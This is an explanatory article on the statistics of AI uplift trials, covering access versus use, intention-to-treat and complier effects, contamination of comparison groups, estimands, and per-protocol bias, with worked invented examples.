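# Effect of AI access versus effect of AI use in uplift trials

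## What an uplift trial compares, and where non-use enters

An uplift trial is a randomised experiment that measures how much an AI model changes what people can accomplish. Researchers recruit volunteers, give a randomly chosen half of them an AI model, set everyone the same task, and compare how well the two halves do. The method comes from medicine, and researchers have applied it to AI in programming, legal work, customer service and education. Some uplift trials study misuse. Their participants are often novices, and the task stands in for part of a harmful project, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network.

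In an uplift trial, some participants who are given a model never open it, others use it badly, and some people in the comparison group find an AI model on their own. The effect of access (the offer of the model, with whatever training and interface come with it) can therefore differ from the effect of use (what a participant does with the model, from never opening it to relying on it throughout). The literature often conflates the two. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about "human uplift studies", the usual name in policy circles, and describe these studies as measuring how far "access to or use of" AI shifts human performance. The definition in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) also joins access and use with "or".

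The meaning of "uplift" also varies. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, apply it to any gain in human performance from AI access. The UK AI Safety Institute ties it to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for differences between one version of a model and the next, with no human involved.

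### Why developers and governments run them

In most tests of AI models, a developer gives the model a set of questions and counts the right answers, without involving human users. This is an inexpensive way to find out what the model knows, but a government worried about bioterrorism needs to know whether a person could do something with the model that they could not do with a search engine. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, call this margin "harmful capability uplift" and note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all promised, in setting their risk thresholds, to watch for something like it. Anthropic's trials on the acquisition of biological weapons contributed to a stricter safety designation for Claude Opus 4, according to Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. The EU's AI Act requires evaluations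 of the most advanced models, and laws in New York and California require developers to report their safety evaluations publicly.

Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon or attack a hospital's network, so they choose proxy tasks that require similar skills. It is unclear how good these proxies are. A practitioner working on a cybersecurity trial told Paskov and colleagues that one big challenge was whether the simulated environments resembled the real cyber world, and that nobody would have reason to care about the result if they did not. Of the 16 studies discussed in those interviews, six concerned biology and seven at least partly addressed worst-case misuse. The median study had 110 participants. Three of the studies will probably never be made public, for commercial or security reasons.

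### The usual arms

In the standard design, participants in one arm have only the internet, and those in the other have the internet plus a model. Both arms get the internet because a would-be attacker already has it, and a comparison with people who had nothing would count help that a search engine also gives as uplift from the model. Some researchers give the comparison group access to human experts or other software. The same model would then show a different uplift, because uplift is measured relative to what the comparison group has.

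Use of AI by people assigned to the group without it is called contamination, and it has become hard to prevent in the internet-only arm. Search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, so Zhang and colleagues told their comparison group to search in a mode that hides those answers. They also logged every request to the models on their own platform, but they could not rule out that someone had used a model elsewhere. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected far more contamination in uplift trials than in drug trials, where patients in the comparison group can seldom get the drug.

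The offer has several parts. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, it consisted of encouragement to use AI, a tool connected to several models, and a research assistant that participants could call on once an hour. A team that offered the same models with a worse interface and no encouragement would be testing a different offer.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a third condition, in which the model does the task alone. This condition helps explain a disappointing result in the other two.

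### Offer, use and outcome

Statisticians define the effect of a treatment in terms of potential outcomes. For a novice attempting a task, the effect of the AI model is the difference between the result she would get with it and the result she would get without it. Nobody can observe both, because she either had the model or she did not. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) bases its discussion of causal inference on a framework of this kind, which Holland took from the statistician Donald Rubin. Random assignment solves the problem for groups, though not for individuals. If chance alone decides who gets access to the model, the two arms are alike on average in talent, patience and everything else, so the internet-only arm shows roughly what the other arm would have done without the offer.

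Three letters keep the pieces apart:

- Z is assignment. It is 1 for a person whom the researchers offer the model and 0 for a person whom they do not.
- D is use. It is 1 for a person who uses the model, under some stated definition of using it, and 0 otherwise.
- Y is the outcome, here 1 for success at the task and 0 for failure.

If every participant followed their assignment, Z and D would be equal for each person, and there would be no difference between access and use. In practice, each participant has two potential values of D, one for whether they would use the model if offered it and one for whether they would find a model anyway if not. Researchers assign Z at random, but participants choose D, and their reasons may well be related to their skill at the task.

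### From the offer to a finished task

Between Z and Y, the participant has to open the model, ask it something useful, get a correct answer, act on it, and carry out the task well enough to succeed.

The clearest numbers on these links come from medicine. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK short descriptions of a patient and asked them to name possible underlying conditions and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each had a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and people in the fourth used whatever they normally would at home. Given the descriptions directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversation with participants, they mentioned one in only 65.7% to 73.2% of cases. Fewer than 34.5% of the participants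 with a chatbot named one in their final answers.

The first drop, from about 95% to about 70%, occurs largely when users ask the model for help. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information, though in seven of those 16 the user added more later. The models also made errors. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

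The second drop comes when users act on the answer. Subtracting the final figure from the figure for conversations shows that in at least three conversations out of ten, a relevant condition came up but the user left it off the final list. Part of the problem was choosing among the suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of which were right, and the conditions participants listed were right only slightly more often (38.7%).

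Non-use was ruled out in this trial because everyone with a chatbot had to use it at least once per case. The step from a correct answer to a completed task was short, since the task was to name the condition. That step is longer in laboratory work, where a novice may read a correct instruction, believe it, and still lack the manual skill to carry it out. The models also date from 2024 and are far behind current ones, so the percentages don't show how well a participant would do today. However, help can be lost at the same steps with any model that responds only when a person asks it something.

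### Four kinds of disappointing use

If the arm with the model does no better than the arm without it, there are at least four possible explanations, and trial reports often do not distinguish between them.

In the simplest case, *non-use*, the participant never opens the model. Her result is then evidence only about how attractive the offer of access was, not about how helpful the model is.

*Shallow use* means that she opens the model but does little with it. She may ask one question on the first day and then go back to watching videos. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that total consumption in the 2025 Active Site laboratory trial ranged from near zero to 1.4 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) per person. Whether people at the bottom of that range count as users depends on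 how D is defined. If it is defined as "opened it at least once", shallow users raise take-up, the share of a group that uses the model, but add almost nothing to the outcome.

In *unskilled use*, a participant may spend hours with the model but leave out the key detail, ask leading questions, or distrust a correct answer. An interviewee at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that with a complete novice who had never used generative AI "you will not see much uplift", but that the same person might succeed after six months of learning about the tools. Researchers call the remedy elicitation, which means getting a model to give the best help it can.

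*Full use of a model that gives wrong advice* is a separate case because the fault lies in the model, not in how the participant uses it. More training in using AI would help her only to the extent that it taught her to catch the errors, but a better model would help her a great deal.

Usage logs will usually identify the first two. Telling unskilled use from wrong advice is harder, but testing the model alone can help. If the model does well alone and people do badly with it, the loss arises in how they work together. If both do badly, the model itself is a large part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues found the first pattern on most of their computer-based biology tests. On a molecular biology test, for example, models alone scored 0.492 and novices with models scored 0.253. They suspect that some novices relied on the models too little; 83.1% of those with access tried to verify what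 a model had given them. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, novices with models scored 0.278 and the best model alone scored 0.211, so people can also improve on what a model does alone.

Both patterns can occur in a single trial. The chatbots that Bean and colleagues tested nearly always identified the condition correctly when working alone, but they chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time. Most of the loss in identifying conditions therefore came from the interaction between users and chatbots, while a user who copied the chatbot's recommended course of action would still have been wrong more than 40% of the time.

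A weakness of the comparison is that someone has to write the question that the model answers alone. An expert who writes a clear, complete question has already done part of the work that a novice has to do herself. A gap between the two scores therefore reflects both poor prompting and the difficulty of knowing what to ask.

### Estimands and intercurrent events

Medical statisticians faced this problem long before AI and have terms for it. An estimand is the exact quantity a trial aims to estimate. The FDA guidance *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), which follows an international standard, distinguishes the estimand from the estimator, the method of calculation, and the estimate, the numerical result. In an uplift trial, the estimand might be the difference in success rates between novices offered a model and novices not offered one, whether or not they ever opened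 it. The estimator would subtract one arm's success rate from the other's, and the estimate would be the result in percentage points.

A full description of an estimand has five parts: the population, the treatments being compared, the outcome, the summary measure (such as a difference or a ratio), and the handling of intercurrent events. An intercurrent event happens after assignment and either changes what the outcome means or leaves no outcome to measure. The FDA guidance counts such events from the start of treatment. *The estimands framework* (Kahan, Hindley and colleagues, 2024) counts them from randomisation, which suits uplift trials better because a person who never opens the model never starts treatment. Under this definition, non-use and contamination are both intercurrent events.

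A participant who drops out by giving up on the model or the task has had an intercurrent event. If the researchers simply failed to collect a participant's result, that is missing data, which needs a statistical correction but does not change the research question.

Kahan and colleagues give an example similar to non-use. A trial compared two ways of giving fluids to patients during emergency bowel surgery. Some patients had their surgery cancelled after randomisation because they had become too ill or had recovered, so the method of giving fluids could not affect them. Researchers could compare the methods among everyone randomised or only among the patients who had the operation. These are two different estimands, and including the cancelled patients pulls the first towards zero. The analogy is imperfect because a hospital knows whose surgery it cancelled in both arms, whereas an uplift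 trial can observe non-use only among people who were offered AI access.

Not everyone agrees that trials must specify all this. Medicines regulators in Europe, the United States and several other places require estimands in applications, but *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on reporting randomised trials, reports that the experts involved could not reach consensus on including them.

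### An invented trial

Suppose researchers randomly assign 100 novices to the internet alone and another 100 to the internet plus an AI model. In each arm, 60 people are would-be users, who would use the model if offered it, and 40 would not. Without the model, the would-be users succeed at the task 20% of the time and the others 10%. With it, the would-be users succeed 40% of the time. The others never open it, so their success rate stays at 10%. Nobody in the internet-only arm gets access to an AI model, and nobody drops out of either arm.

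| | Internet only | Internet plus model |
|---|---|---|
| Would-be users (60 per arm) | 12 succeed (20%) | 24 succeed (40%) |
| Others (40 per arm) | 4 succeed (10%) | 4 succeed (10%) |
| Whole arm (100) | 16 succeed (16%) | 28 succeed (28%) |

The would-be users are better at the task even without the model. That assumption is plausible, since people who take up a new tool may also be more motivated or more capable than people who ignore it. However, the researchers cannot see the whole table. In the arm with the model, they can fill in every row because they can tell from the logs who used it. In the internet-only arm, they see 16 successes among 100 people but cannot tell that 12 of the 16 were would-be users.

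## The effect of offering a model

In the invented trial, 28% of the novices offered the model succeed, compared with 16% of those with only the internet. The difference of 12 percentage points is the intention-to-treat effect, which compares everyone offered the model with everyone not offered it, whatever they then did. The calculation includes the 40 people who were offered the model but never opened it, four of whom succeeded.

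The term "intention-to-treat" comes from medicine, where patients whom doctors intended to treat stay in the treatment group for the analysis even if they never take the drug. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) defines the effect the same way for AI tools and notes that outside trials, too, some people who are offered a tool never adopt it.

To define the effect formally, write Y(1) for the result a person would get if researchers offered her the model, and Y(0) for the result she would get if they did not. Each already includes her reaction to the offer, so for someone who would never open the model the two will usually be the same. Then:

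intention-to-treat effect = average of Y(1) − average of Y(0)

Both averages run over everyone in the trial, and subtracting one arm's success rate from the other's gives the estimate.

### Why random assignment survives non-use

Would-be users are better at the task even without the model, but this does not distort the 12-point difference, because researchers randomly assign people to arms before anyone decides whether to open the model. On average, the internet-only arm contains as many would-be users as the other arm, and the researchers don't need to know who they are.

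This protection holds only if researchers count each person in the arm they were randomly assigned to, even if they later behaved like a member of the other arm. Researchers must also record results for people who abandon the model. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), the international standard behind the FDA guidance, warns that people who stop a treatment and go unobserved will often differ from those who continue. And one participant's assignment must not affect another's result, as it would if a novice with the model passed its answers to a friend without it. In the Active Site laboratory trial, the two arms worked in separate spaces, and Hong and colleagues barred the internet-only arm from messaging apps and email.

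Even then, random assignment balances the arms only on average. With 100 people per arm, the 95% confidence interval around the 12 points runs from about 1 to 23.

### The dilution formula

An effect of 12 points could come from a model that helps many people a little or a few people a lot. To separate the two, sort participants by what they would do under each assignment. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, a guide from a network of researchers who run field experiments, gives the standard names:

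- Compliers use the model if offered it and not otherwise.
- Never-takers do not use it in either case.
- Always-takers use a model in either case.
- Defiers use a model only if nobody offers them one.

The effect of the offer on the whole trial is the average of its effects on these groups, weighted by their size. Now assume that the offer changes outcomes only by changing use, which is called the exclusion restriction. The offer then does nothing for never-takers or always-takers, because it does not change what they use. Assume also that there are no defiers. Only the compliers remain:

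effect of the offer = share of compliers × average effect of use among compliers

Nobody can identify every complier, but take-up reveals how many there are. In the arm with the offer, the users are compliers and always-takers. In the other arm, they are always-takers alone. Subtracting one take-up rate from the other leaves the share of compliers, so:

effect of the offer = difference in take-up between the arms × average effect of use among people whose use the offer changed

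In the invented trial, take-up is 60% in one arm and zero in the other, and use raises the compliers' success rate by 20 points. The effect of offering the model is therefore 60% of 20, or 12 points. It would also be 12 points if take-up were 30% and the effect of use were 40 points, or if take-up were 100% and the effect of use were 12 points. A reader who sees only the 12 points cannot tell these cases apart, but dividing the 12 points by the difference in take-up between the arms gives an estimate of the effect on compliers.

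The intention-to-treat effect requires neither of the two assumptions. Suppose the offer comes with a workshop on planning a project, which raises the never-takers' success rate from 10% to 15% and does nothing for anyone else. That adds two successes and raises the effect of the offer to 14 points. This figure correctly measures the effect of the offer, but under the formula all 14 points would count as an effect of using the model.

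*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also lists two ways that people in the comparison group can react to being left out. Some lose heart and try less, which makes the model look better than it is, while others work harder to prove they can manage without it, which makes it look worse. In both cases the trial itself causes part of the measured difference, since a novice working at home doesn't know that someone else has been given a model. A defier is perhaps someone who would have ignored the offer of a model but turns to a chatbot out of pique when she doesn't get the offer. If a trial had many defiers, their gains from using chatbots would lower the model's measured effect.

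### When the comparison group finds a model

Suppose that 10 of the 100 people in the internet-only arm, all would-be users, find a model on their own, and it helps them as much as it helps other users. Their success rate rises from 20% to 40%, which adds two successes and raises the arm's success rate from 16% to 18%. The other arm stays at 28%, so the measured effect falls to 10 points, although the model is as helpful as before. The dilution formula gives the same result, because the difference in take-up is now 50 points, and 50% of the 20-point effect of use is 10 points. The confidence interval, from about −2 to 22, now includes zero.

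Ten per cent is not a high rate compared with other fields. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination* found 23 mental health trials that had measured what share of the comparison group received the treatment. The median was 13%, and the middle half of the trials ranged from 5% to 33%. In the exit survey at Active Site, 4 of the 76 people in the internet-only arm, or about 5%, admitted to some AI use. People who broke a trial's rules have a reason to hide it, so a survey may undercount them.

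The measured effect also depends on who finds a model and which model they find. If the ten were the people the model helps most, and it raised their success rate by 40 points instead of 20, the internet-only arm would reach 20% and the measured effect would fall to 8 points. If they found only a weak free model while the trial offered a strong one, the measured effect would fall by less, and a yes-or-no measure of use would not capture the difference between the two models.

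Statisticians disagree about whether a bigger trial solves the problem of contamination. Torgerson (2001) argued that researchers can often overcome it by recruiting more people. According to *Heterogeneity in pragmatic randomised trials*, contamination that differs between the arms biases the estimate, and adding participants does not remove the bias. Which view is right depends on the estimand. With enough people, the researchers in the invented trial could distinguish the 10-point difference from zero and show that the offer has an effect. However large the trial, the estimate would still settle at 10, which is the correct effect of the offer where some people find AI anyway, but not of having AI compared with having none.

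Torgerson weighed larger samples against cluster trials, in which researchers assign whole groups, such as clinics or classes, to reduce mixing between the two arms. He calculated that cluster trials need fewer people in total only if contamination exceeds 30%. Clustering is also weaker in an AI trial because, although it can stop participants from passing the treatment to each other, it doesn't stop anyone with a phone from opening a public chatbot.

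### The cost in participants

A diluted effect is harder to distinguish from chance. J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide from a research centre that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, shows how much harder, using c for take-up in the arm with the offer and s for take-up in the comparison arm. The smallest effect of use that a trial can reliably detect is proportional to 1/(c − s), and the number of participants needed to detect a given effect is proportional to the square of that. The square arises because random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of participants, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many participants.

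| Difference in take-up | Participants needed, relative to full take-up |
|---|---|
| 100 points | 1 |
| 80 points | 1.6 times |
| 60 points | 2.8 times |
| 50 points | 4 times |
| 10 points | 100 times |

The ten people who found a model therefore moved the invented trial from the third row of the table to the fourth. By the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), detecting a rise from 20% to 40% would take about 80 people per arm if everyone were a would-be user and took up the offer. The diluted comparison of 16% with 28% would take about 180 per arm, and the contaminated comparison of 18% with 28% would take about 275. These numbers grow somewhat more slowly than the table suggests, because the rule assumes that results vary equally in every case. With 100 people per arm, the invented trial would detect its 12-point effect little more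 than half the time.

The rule also assumes that use helps everyone equally, or at least that the people who would gain most are no more likely to take up the offer. In the World Bank's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited*, the economist David McKenzie calculates what happens when this assumption fails, using figures based on a financial education programme taken up by only 0.8% of the people offered it. At full take-up, the chance of detecting the effect was 99.7%. At 50% take-up, it fell to 64.7% if take-up was unrelated to how much people would benefit, but only to 90.4% if the people who would gain most were exactly the ones who signed up. At 5% take-up, the chance was very low in either case.

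The novices who would benefit most from the model may not be the ones who use it. McKenzie gives the example of badly managed firms that turn down the help they need because they don't know they are badly managed. Similarly, a novice who overrates her laboratory skills could ignore the model. This is a reason to follow J-PAL's advice to be pessimistic about take-up when planning a trial.

### Five strategies for intercurrent events

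Estimating the intention-to-treat effect is one way to handle non-use, contamination and other intercurrent events. ICH describes five strategies, each of which defines a different estimand. Researchers may use different strategies for different events in the same trial.

Under the *treatment policy* strategy, researchers use each person's result whether or not the event occurred. If they apply it to both non-use and contamination, they get the intention-to-treat effect, which is 10 points in the contaminated trial. Hong and colleagues chose this strategy for their main outcome. The strategy requires few assumptions if the researchers follow everyone to the end. ICH suggests reporting the effect alongside how often the event occurred in each arm, which in an uplift trial means reporting take-up in both arms.

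With a *hypothetical* strategy, researchers ask what would have happened if the event had not occurred, such as how the internet-only arm would have done if nobody in it had found a model. In the invented trial, 16% of that arm would have succeeded, which restores the effect to 12 points. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* notes that health economists often want this comparison because they are weighing a treatment against its complete absence. But nobody observes the hypothetical result. If the researchers removed the ten contaminated people, the remaining 90 would have a success rate of 15.6%, which is slightly too low because the ten were more capable than average.

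ICH also asks researchers to say exactly which hypothetical they mean. "If the comparison group had not used AI" could describe people blocked by a firewall or people who did not want to use AI. It is even harder to say what would have happened if everyone who ignored the model had used it, because the answer depends on what would have changed their minds.

A *composite* strategy makes the event part of the outcome. In a trial on misuse, researchers could count a participant as a failure if the developer suspended her account for suspicious requests, even if she later finished the task with a search engine. That is reasonable if a suspension would end a real project. Counting non-use as failure would make less sense, because people who never open the model can still complete the task. Four of them did in the original invented trial, and counting them as failures would cut the effect from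 12 points to 8.

The *while on treatment* strategy uses only data from before the event. If participants in a long laboratory trial give up at different times, researchers could compare how many steps they completed before they stopped. But the model may also affect when people give up. If it keeps discouraged novices working for two more weeks, they will complete more steps partly because they had more time, so researchers should also report how long people continued.

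Finally, the *principal stratum* strategy changes the population. Researchers estimate the effect only among people who would react to assignment in a particular way, such as the would-be users, for whom the effect is 20 points. Membership in this group depends on how a person would behave under each assignment, so people who used the model in one arm are not comparable to those who avoided AI in the other. ICH warns that this strategy usually requires strong assumptions.

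Fleming (2025) regrets that many trials, influenced by the ICH document, have proposed hypothetical, while on treatment or principal stratum strategies for their main outcomes, and objects to how these strategies use events after randomisation. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* similarly recommends the intention-to-treat effect as the main result for AI trials, with the complier effect as a "sensitivity check". That label is misleading in ICH's terms, because a sensitivity analysis tests the assumptions behind an estimate of one estimand. The complier effect is a different estimand, so it can differ widely from the intention-to-treat effect without casting doubt on either result.

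### No offer is bare

Intention-to-treat analysis estimates the combined effect of everything the researchers did differently for the two arms, including the model, the interface, the safeguards, the hours of access and any encouragement.

Active Site offered participants models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which they could use only during four-hour sessions on laptops and phones that the study provided. The safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests were off. Active Site added GPT-5 about two weeks before the end of the study and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. The result is therefore an average over a changing set of models, without the safeguards that the public would have met. A trial of the same models with the classifiers on could have had the same take-up but a smaller effect, because some users would have asked for help and been refused.

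All participants in the Active Site trial had four hours of instruction in using AI before they were randomly assigned to an arm. Since both arms received it, the training alone cannot explain a difference between them, but it may have changed how much the models helped the participants who had them. The estimate therefore applies to novices who have had such training. If only the arm with the models had been trained, the difference between the arms would have included the effect of anything useful the training taught, even to participants who then never opened a model.

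*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises against bundling AI with training or a better interface. It suggests giving the comparison group an identical screen with the AI features switched off. This is good advice for isolating the model's contribution, but it is less suitable for measuring what a whole product does for people, because the interface is part of the product. Researchers who want both answers could use four arms, with and without the model and with and without the training, but they would have to recruit many more people.

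Encouragement changes who the users are. EGAP notes that phone calls and cash incentives can persuade different people to take up a treatment, so two trials of the same treatment can have different compliers. Suppose daily reminders in the original invented trial persuade 20 of the 40 non-users to open the model. These new users are less capable or less interested than the original users, and the model raises their success rate only from 10% to 15%. Take-up rises from 60% to 80%, but the effect of the offer rises only from 12 points to 13. Someone who assumed the new users would gain 20 points, like the original users, would have predicted 16.

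More encouragement to use AI is not always better. ICH cautions that measures to prevent events that would normally occur in practice can make a trial less representative of ordinary use. The participants in Zhang and colleagues' study, for example, had been urged to use AI, and novices without that encouragement might use it less.

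## Comparing only the people who used the model

A reader who wants to know what the model does for its users may be tempted to leave out the 40 people in the invented trial who never opened it. Medical researchers face the same temptation, especially when they study harm. *Guidelines for estimating causal effects in pragmatic randomized trials* (Murray, Swanson and colleagues, 2019) discusses a trial of hormone therapy in which only 58% of the women assigned to the therapy were still taking it after six years. Assignment to the therapy raised the eight-year risk of breast cancer by an estimated 0.83 percentage points, and continuous use raised it by an estimated 1.44. A woman deciding whether to take the therapy for years needs the second estimate. In a trial on misuse, uplift is the harm, so an estimate diluted by non-use could lead a government to underestimate the danger.

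The 1.44 came from a statistical adjustment for differences between women who kept taking the therapy and women who stopped. Simply dropping the women who stopped could have given a different answer.

### Dropping the non-users

A per-protocol comparison includes only participants who followed the trial's rules. If the rule in the model arm is to use the model, 60 people remain in that arm, and 24 of them (40%) succeeded. All 100 people in the internet-only arm followed their rule to avoid AI, so all of them remain, and 16% succeeded. The per-protocol difference is therefore 24 percentage points.

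An as-treated comparison ignores random assignment and compares everyone who used a model with everyone who did not. The 140 non-users are the whole internet-only arm plus the 40 people who ignored the offer. Twenty of the 140 succeeded (14.3%), about 26 points below the rate for users.

The true effect of use is 20 points. To find it, the researchers would have to compare the 60 users with the would-be users in the internet-only arm, whom they cannot identify. Random assignment did nothing to make 60 self-selected members of one arm resemble all 100 members of the other. The same error arises in both comparisons:

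estimate = effect of use among users + (users' success rate had they not used the model − comparison group's success rate)

The part in brackets is the selection bias. It is 20 − 16 = 4 points in the per-protocol comparison and 20 − 14.3 = 5.7 points in the as-treated one. Recruiting more people would narrow the confidence interval but would not reduce the bias.

The selection could also run the other way. The would-be users might be the weaker novices, who succeed 10% of the time without the model and 30% with it, while the others succeed 25% of the time.

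| | Stronger novices use the model | Weaker novices use the model |
|---|---|---|
| Would-be users, without and with the model | 20%, 40% | 10%, 30% |
| Others | 10% | 25% |
| Whole arm, internet only | 16% | 16% |
| Whole arm, internet plus model | 28% | 28% |
| Effect of the offer | 12 points | 12 points |
| True effect of use among users | 20 points | 20 points |
| Per-protocol comparison | 24 points | 14 points |
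| As-treated comparison | 26 points | 11 points |

The per-protocol figure has fallen from 24 points to 14, although take-up, the totals for each arm and the true effect of use are unchanged. Someone who sees only one of these figures cannot tell whether it is too high or too low. Mo, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical considerations in the design and analysis of non-inferiority trials*, simulated 18 patterns of non-adherence and also found that the direction of the per-protocol bias depends on how participants' characteristics affect both adherence and the outcome.

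One clue is the success rate of non-users in the arm with the model, which was 10% in the first version and 25% in the second, compared with 16% for the whole internet-only arm. This clue is reliable only if the exclusion restriction holds, and in that case researchers can instead use instrumental-variable estimation, which divides the effect of the offer by the difference in take-up between the arms.

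A per-protocol comparison is unbiased if non-use is unrelated to the outcome. If a server fault had locked 40 randomly chosen people out of the model, the remaining 60 would have been a fair sample of the arm. Mo and colleagues found no bias in simulations of this kind.

Contamination barely changes the per-protocol and as-treated figures. In the earlier example, the ten people who found a model cut the effect of the offer to 10 points, but they would leave these two figures at about 24 and 26 respectively. This stability may make the two comparisons look more trustworthy than the intention-to-treat effect, but both are still wrong by about as much as before.

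### Who uses the model most

One reason for the bias is that able or motivated people may use the model more. A novice who arrives on time, reads carefully and tries every resource will probably try the model too, but would have done better than average without it.

The best-known evidence of this pattern comes from the Coronary Drug Project, a trial of heart drugs in men who had already had a heart attack. Five-year survival was 10.9 percentage points higher among men who took their placebo pills reliably than among men who did not (Murray and Hernán, 2018, *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*). The pills contained no drug, so the difference probably arose because the men who took them reliably were healthier or looked after themselves better in other ways.

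Comparing only the people who used the model can also make it look less helpful than it is, because people who are stuck have more reason to ask for help. In an uplift trial, a novice who already understands a step has no need to ask about it, while one who has failed at it three times may send the model 50 messages and then fail again. Murray and colleagues describe a similar problem in medicine, where doctors may give a new treatment to the sickest patients regardless of their assignment, which makes the treatment look worse than it is.

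Keenness and being stuck can both lead the same person to use the model. A keen novice may open it on the first day, then use it most heavily in the week when her work goes badly. Researchers could measure her keenness with a questionnaire before the trial because it is fairly stable, but they would have to keep measuring whether she is stuck because that changes from day to day.

### Usage and success within one arm

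Researchers often look for a correlation between use and success among the people who had the model. This as-treated comparison within a single arm can be even more misleading. The benefit of use was 20 points in both versions of the invented trial, but users in that arm outperformed non-users by 30 points in the original (40% against 10%) and by only 5 points with the selection reversed (30% against 25%).

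The correlation can even have the wrong sign. Suppose would-be users succeed 5% of the time without the model and 25% with it, and the others succeed 32.5% of the time. The arms still have success rates of 16% and 28%, but users do worse than non-users even though the model made them five times as likely to succeed. But if the model were useless and would-be users succeeded 20% of the time with or without it, they would still outperform the original trial's non-users by 10 points.

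Counting messages instead of users creates another problem, because people may stop using the model once they succeed. Suppose two equally able novices each send 20 messages a day. One finishes on day 10, after 200 messages, and the other is still trying on day 39, after 780. The one who failed has used the model almost four times as much, partly because she failed. Averaging use per session removes this problem, but people may still ask more in sessions that go badly.

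A correlation of this kind is therefore not evidence for or against the idea that using the model helps. Hong and colleagues found that token use per session did not predict success at one of the laboratory tasks. One would expect this result if the models were useless, but also if they were useful and struggling participants relied on them most.

### Three filters called "per protocol"

The label "per protocol" does not show which participants the researchers removed. Some researchers remove people who missed sessions, others remove people who never used the model, and others remove everyone except heavy users.

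An *attendance* filter keeps people who turned up, whether or not they used the model. In the Active Site laboratory trial, the main requirement for the per-protocol group was attending at least 35 of 39 sessions. An *any use* filter removes only people who never used what the researchers offered. *Blood Pressure Changes After a Health Promotion Program Among Mexican Workers*, a report on a workplace trial, used this filter, defining non-adherence as taking part in none of the programme's activities. A *heavy use* filter keeps only people whose use passes some threshold. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the example of using the assigned AI tool for more than 80% of tasks.

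These filters can produce very different numbers from the same data. Suppose everyone in the original invented trial attended every session, and 20 of the 60 users were heavy users. These 20 are especially able and would have succeeded 40% of the time without the model, while the 40 light users would have succeeded 10% of the time. The model adds 20 percentage points for everyone who uses it, so heavy users succeed 60% of the time and light users 30%.

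| Filter | People kept in the arm with the model | Success rate | Difference from the internet-only arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance | 100 | 28% | 12 points |
| Any use | 60 | 40% | 24 points |
| Heavy use | 20 | 60% | 44 points |

In this example, heavy use helps exactly as much as light use, so the 44 points are not evidence that heavy use helps more.

The attendance filter gives the same result as intention-to-treat analysis here only because nobody missed a session. If 20 people in the internet-only arm who would have failed anyway had become discouraged and quit, while their counterparts in the other arm kept working because they had the model, the internet-only success rate among attendees would be 16 out of 80, or 20%. The difference between the arms would then shrink to 8 percentage points. An attendance filter can therefore introduce selection bias even if researchers apply it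 identically to both arms.

*Strengthening causal inference from randomised controlled trials of complex interventions* states that "protocol" in a per-protocol analysis should refer to the intervention rather than to data collection. By that standard, restricting the analysis to people who attended makes it per-protocol only if attendance is part of what the researchers are testing. In a trial of AI access, someone could attend every session without ever opening the model.

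Cook and DeLong (2019), in *Analyses of randomized controlled trials in the presence of noncompliance*, report that the investigators they work with often confuse intention-to-treat, as-treated and per-protocol analyses. The term "as-treated" also has more than one meaning. In *Statistical Methods to Adjust for Treatment Switching in Real‐World Clinical Studies*, it means using each participant's data only until they switch treatments, which is closer to the while-on-treatment strategy. The EQUATOR Network's *21b. Definition of who is included in each analysis*, part of the CONSORT 2025 guideline, advises authors to avoid the term "per protocol" and say exactly whom they included. Reports of uplift trials should do the same, using a short description such as "opened the model at least once".

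### Estimating the effect of following the protocol

A per-protocol effect is an estimand, a quantity to be estimated, whereas a per-protocol comparison is a calculation that may not estimate it correctly. Murray and colleagues define the effect as that of receiving the assigned treatment strategies throughout the trial, as the protocol specifies. In an uplift trial, this would be the difference between everyone using the model as instructed and nobody using AI. Hernán, an epidemiologist at Harvard, considers per-protocol effects necessary but naive per-protocol analyses dangerous. He and the statistician James Robins set out an approach to estimating these effects in *Per-Protocol Analyses of Pragmatic Trials* (2017), and Murray and colleagues developed it into detailed guidelines.

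The protocol has to define what counts as following it. In one heart-drug trial, patients were supposed to stop the drug if they developed kidney problems or low blood pressure, so a patient who stopped for either reason was still following the protocol. The equivalent rule in an uplift trial might be to consult the model after 15 minutes without progress. A novice who never got stuck could follow that rule without sending any messages, but she would be classified as a non-user under a rule such as "use the model for 80% of tasks".

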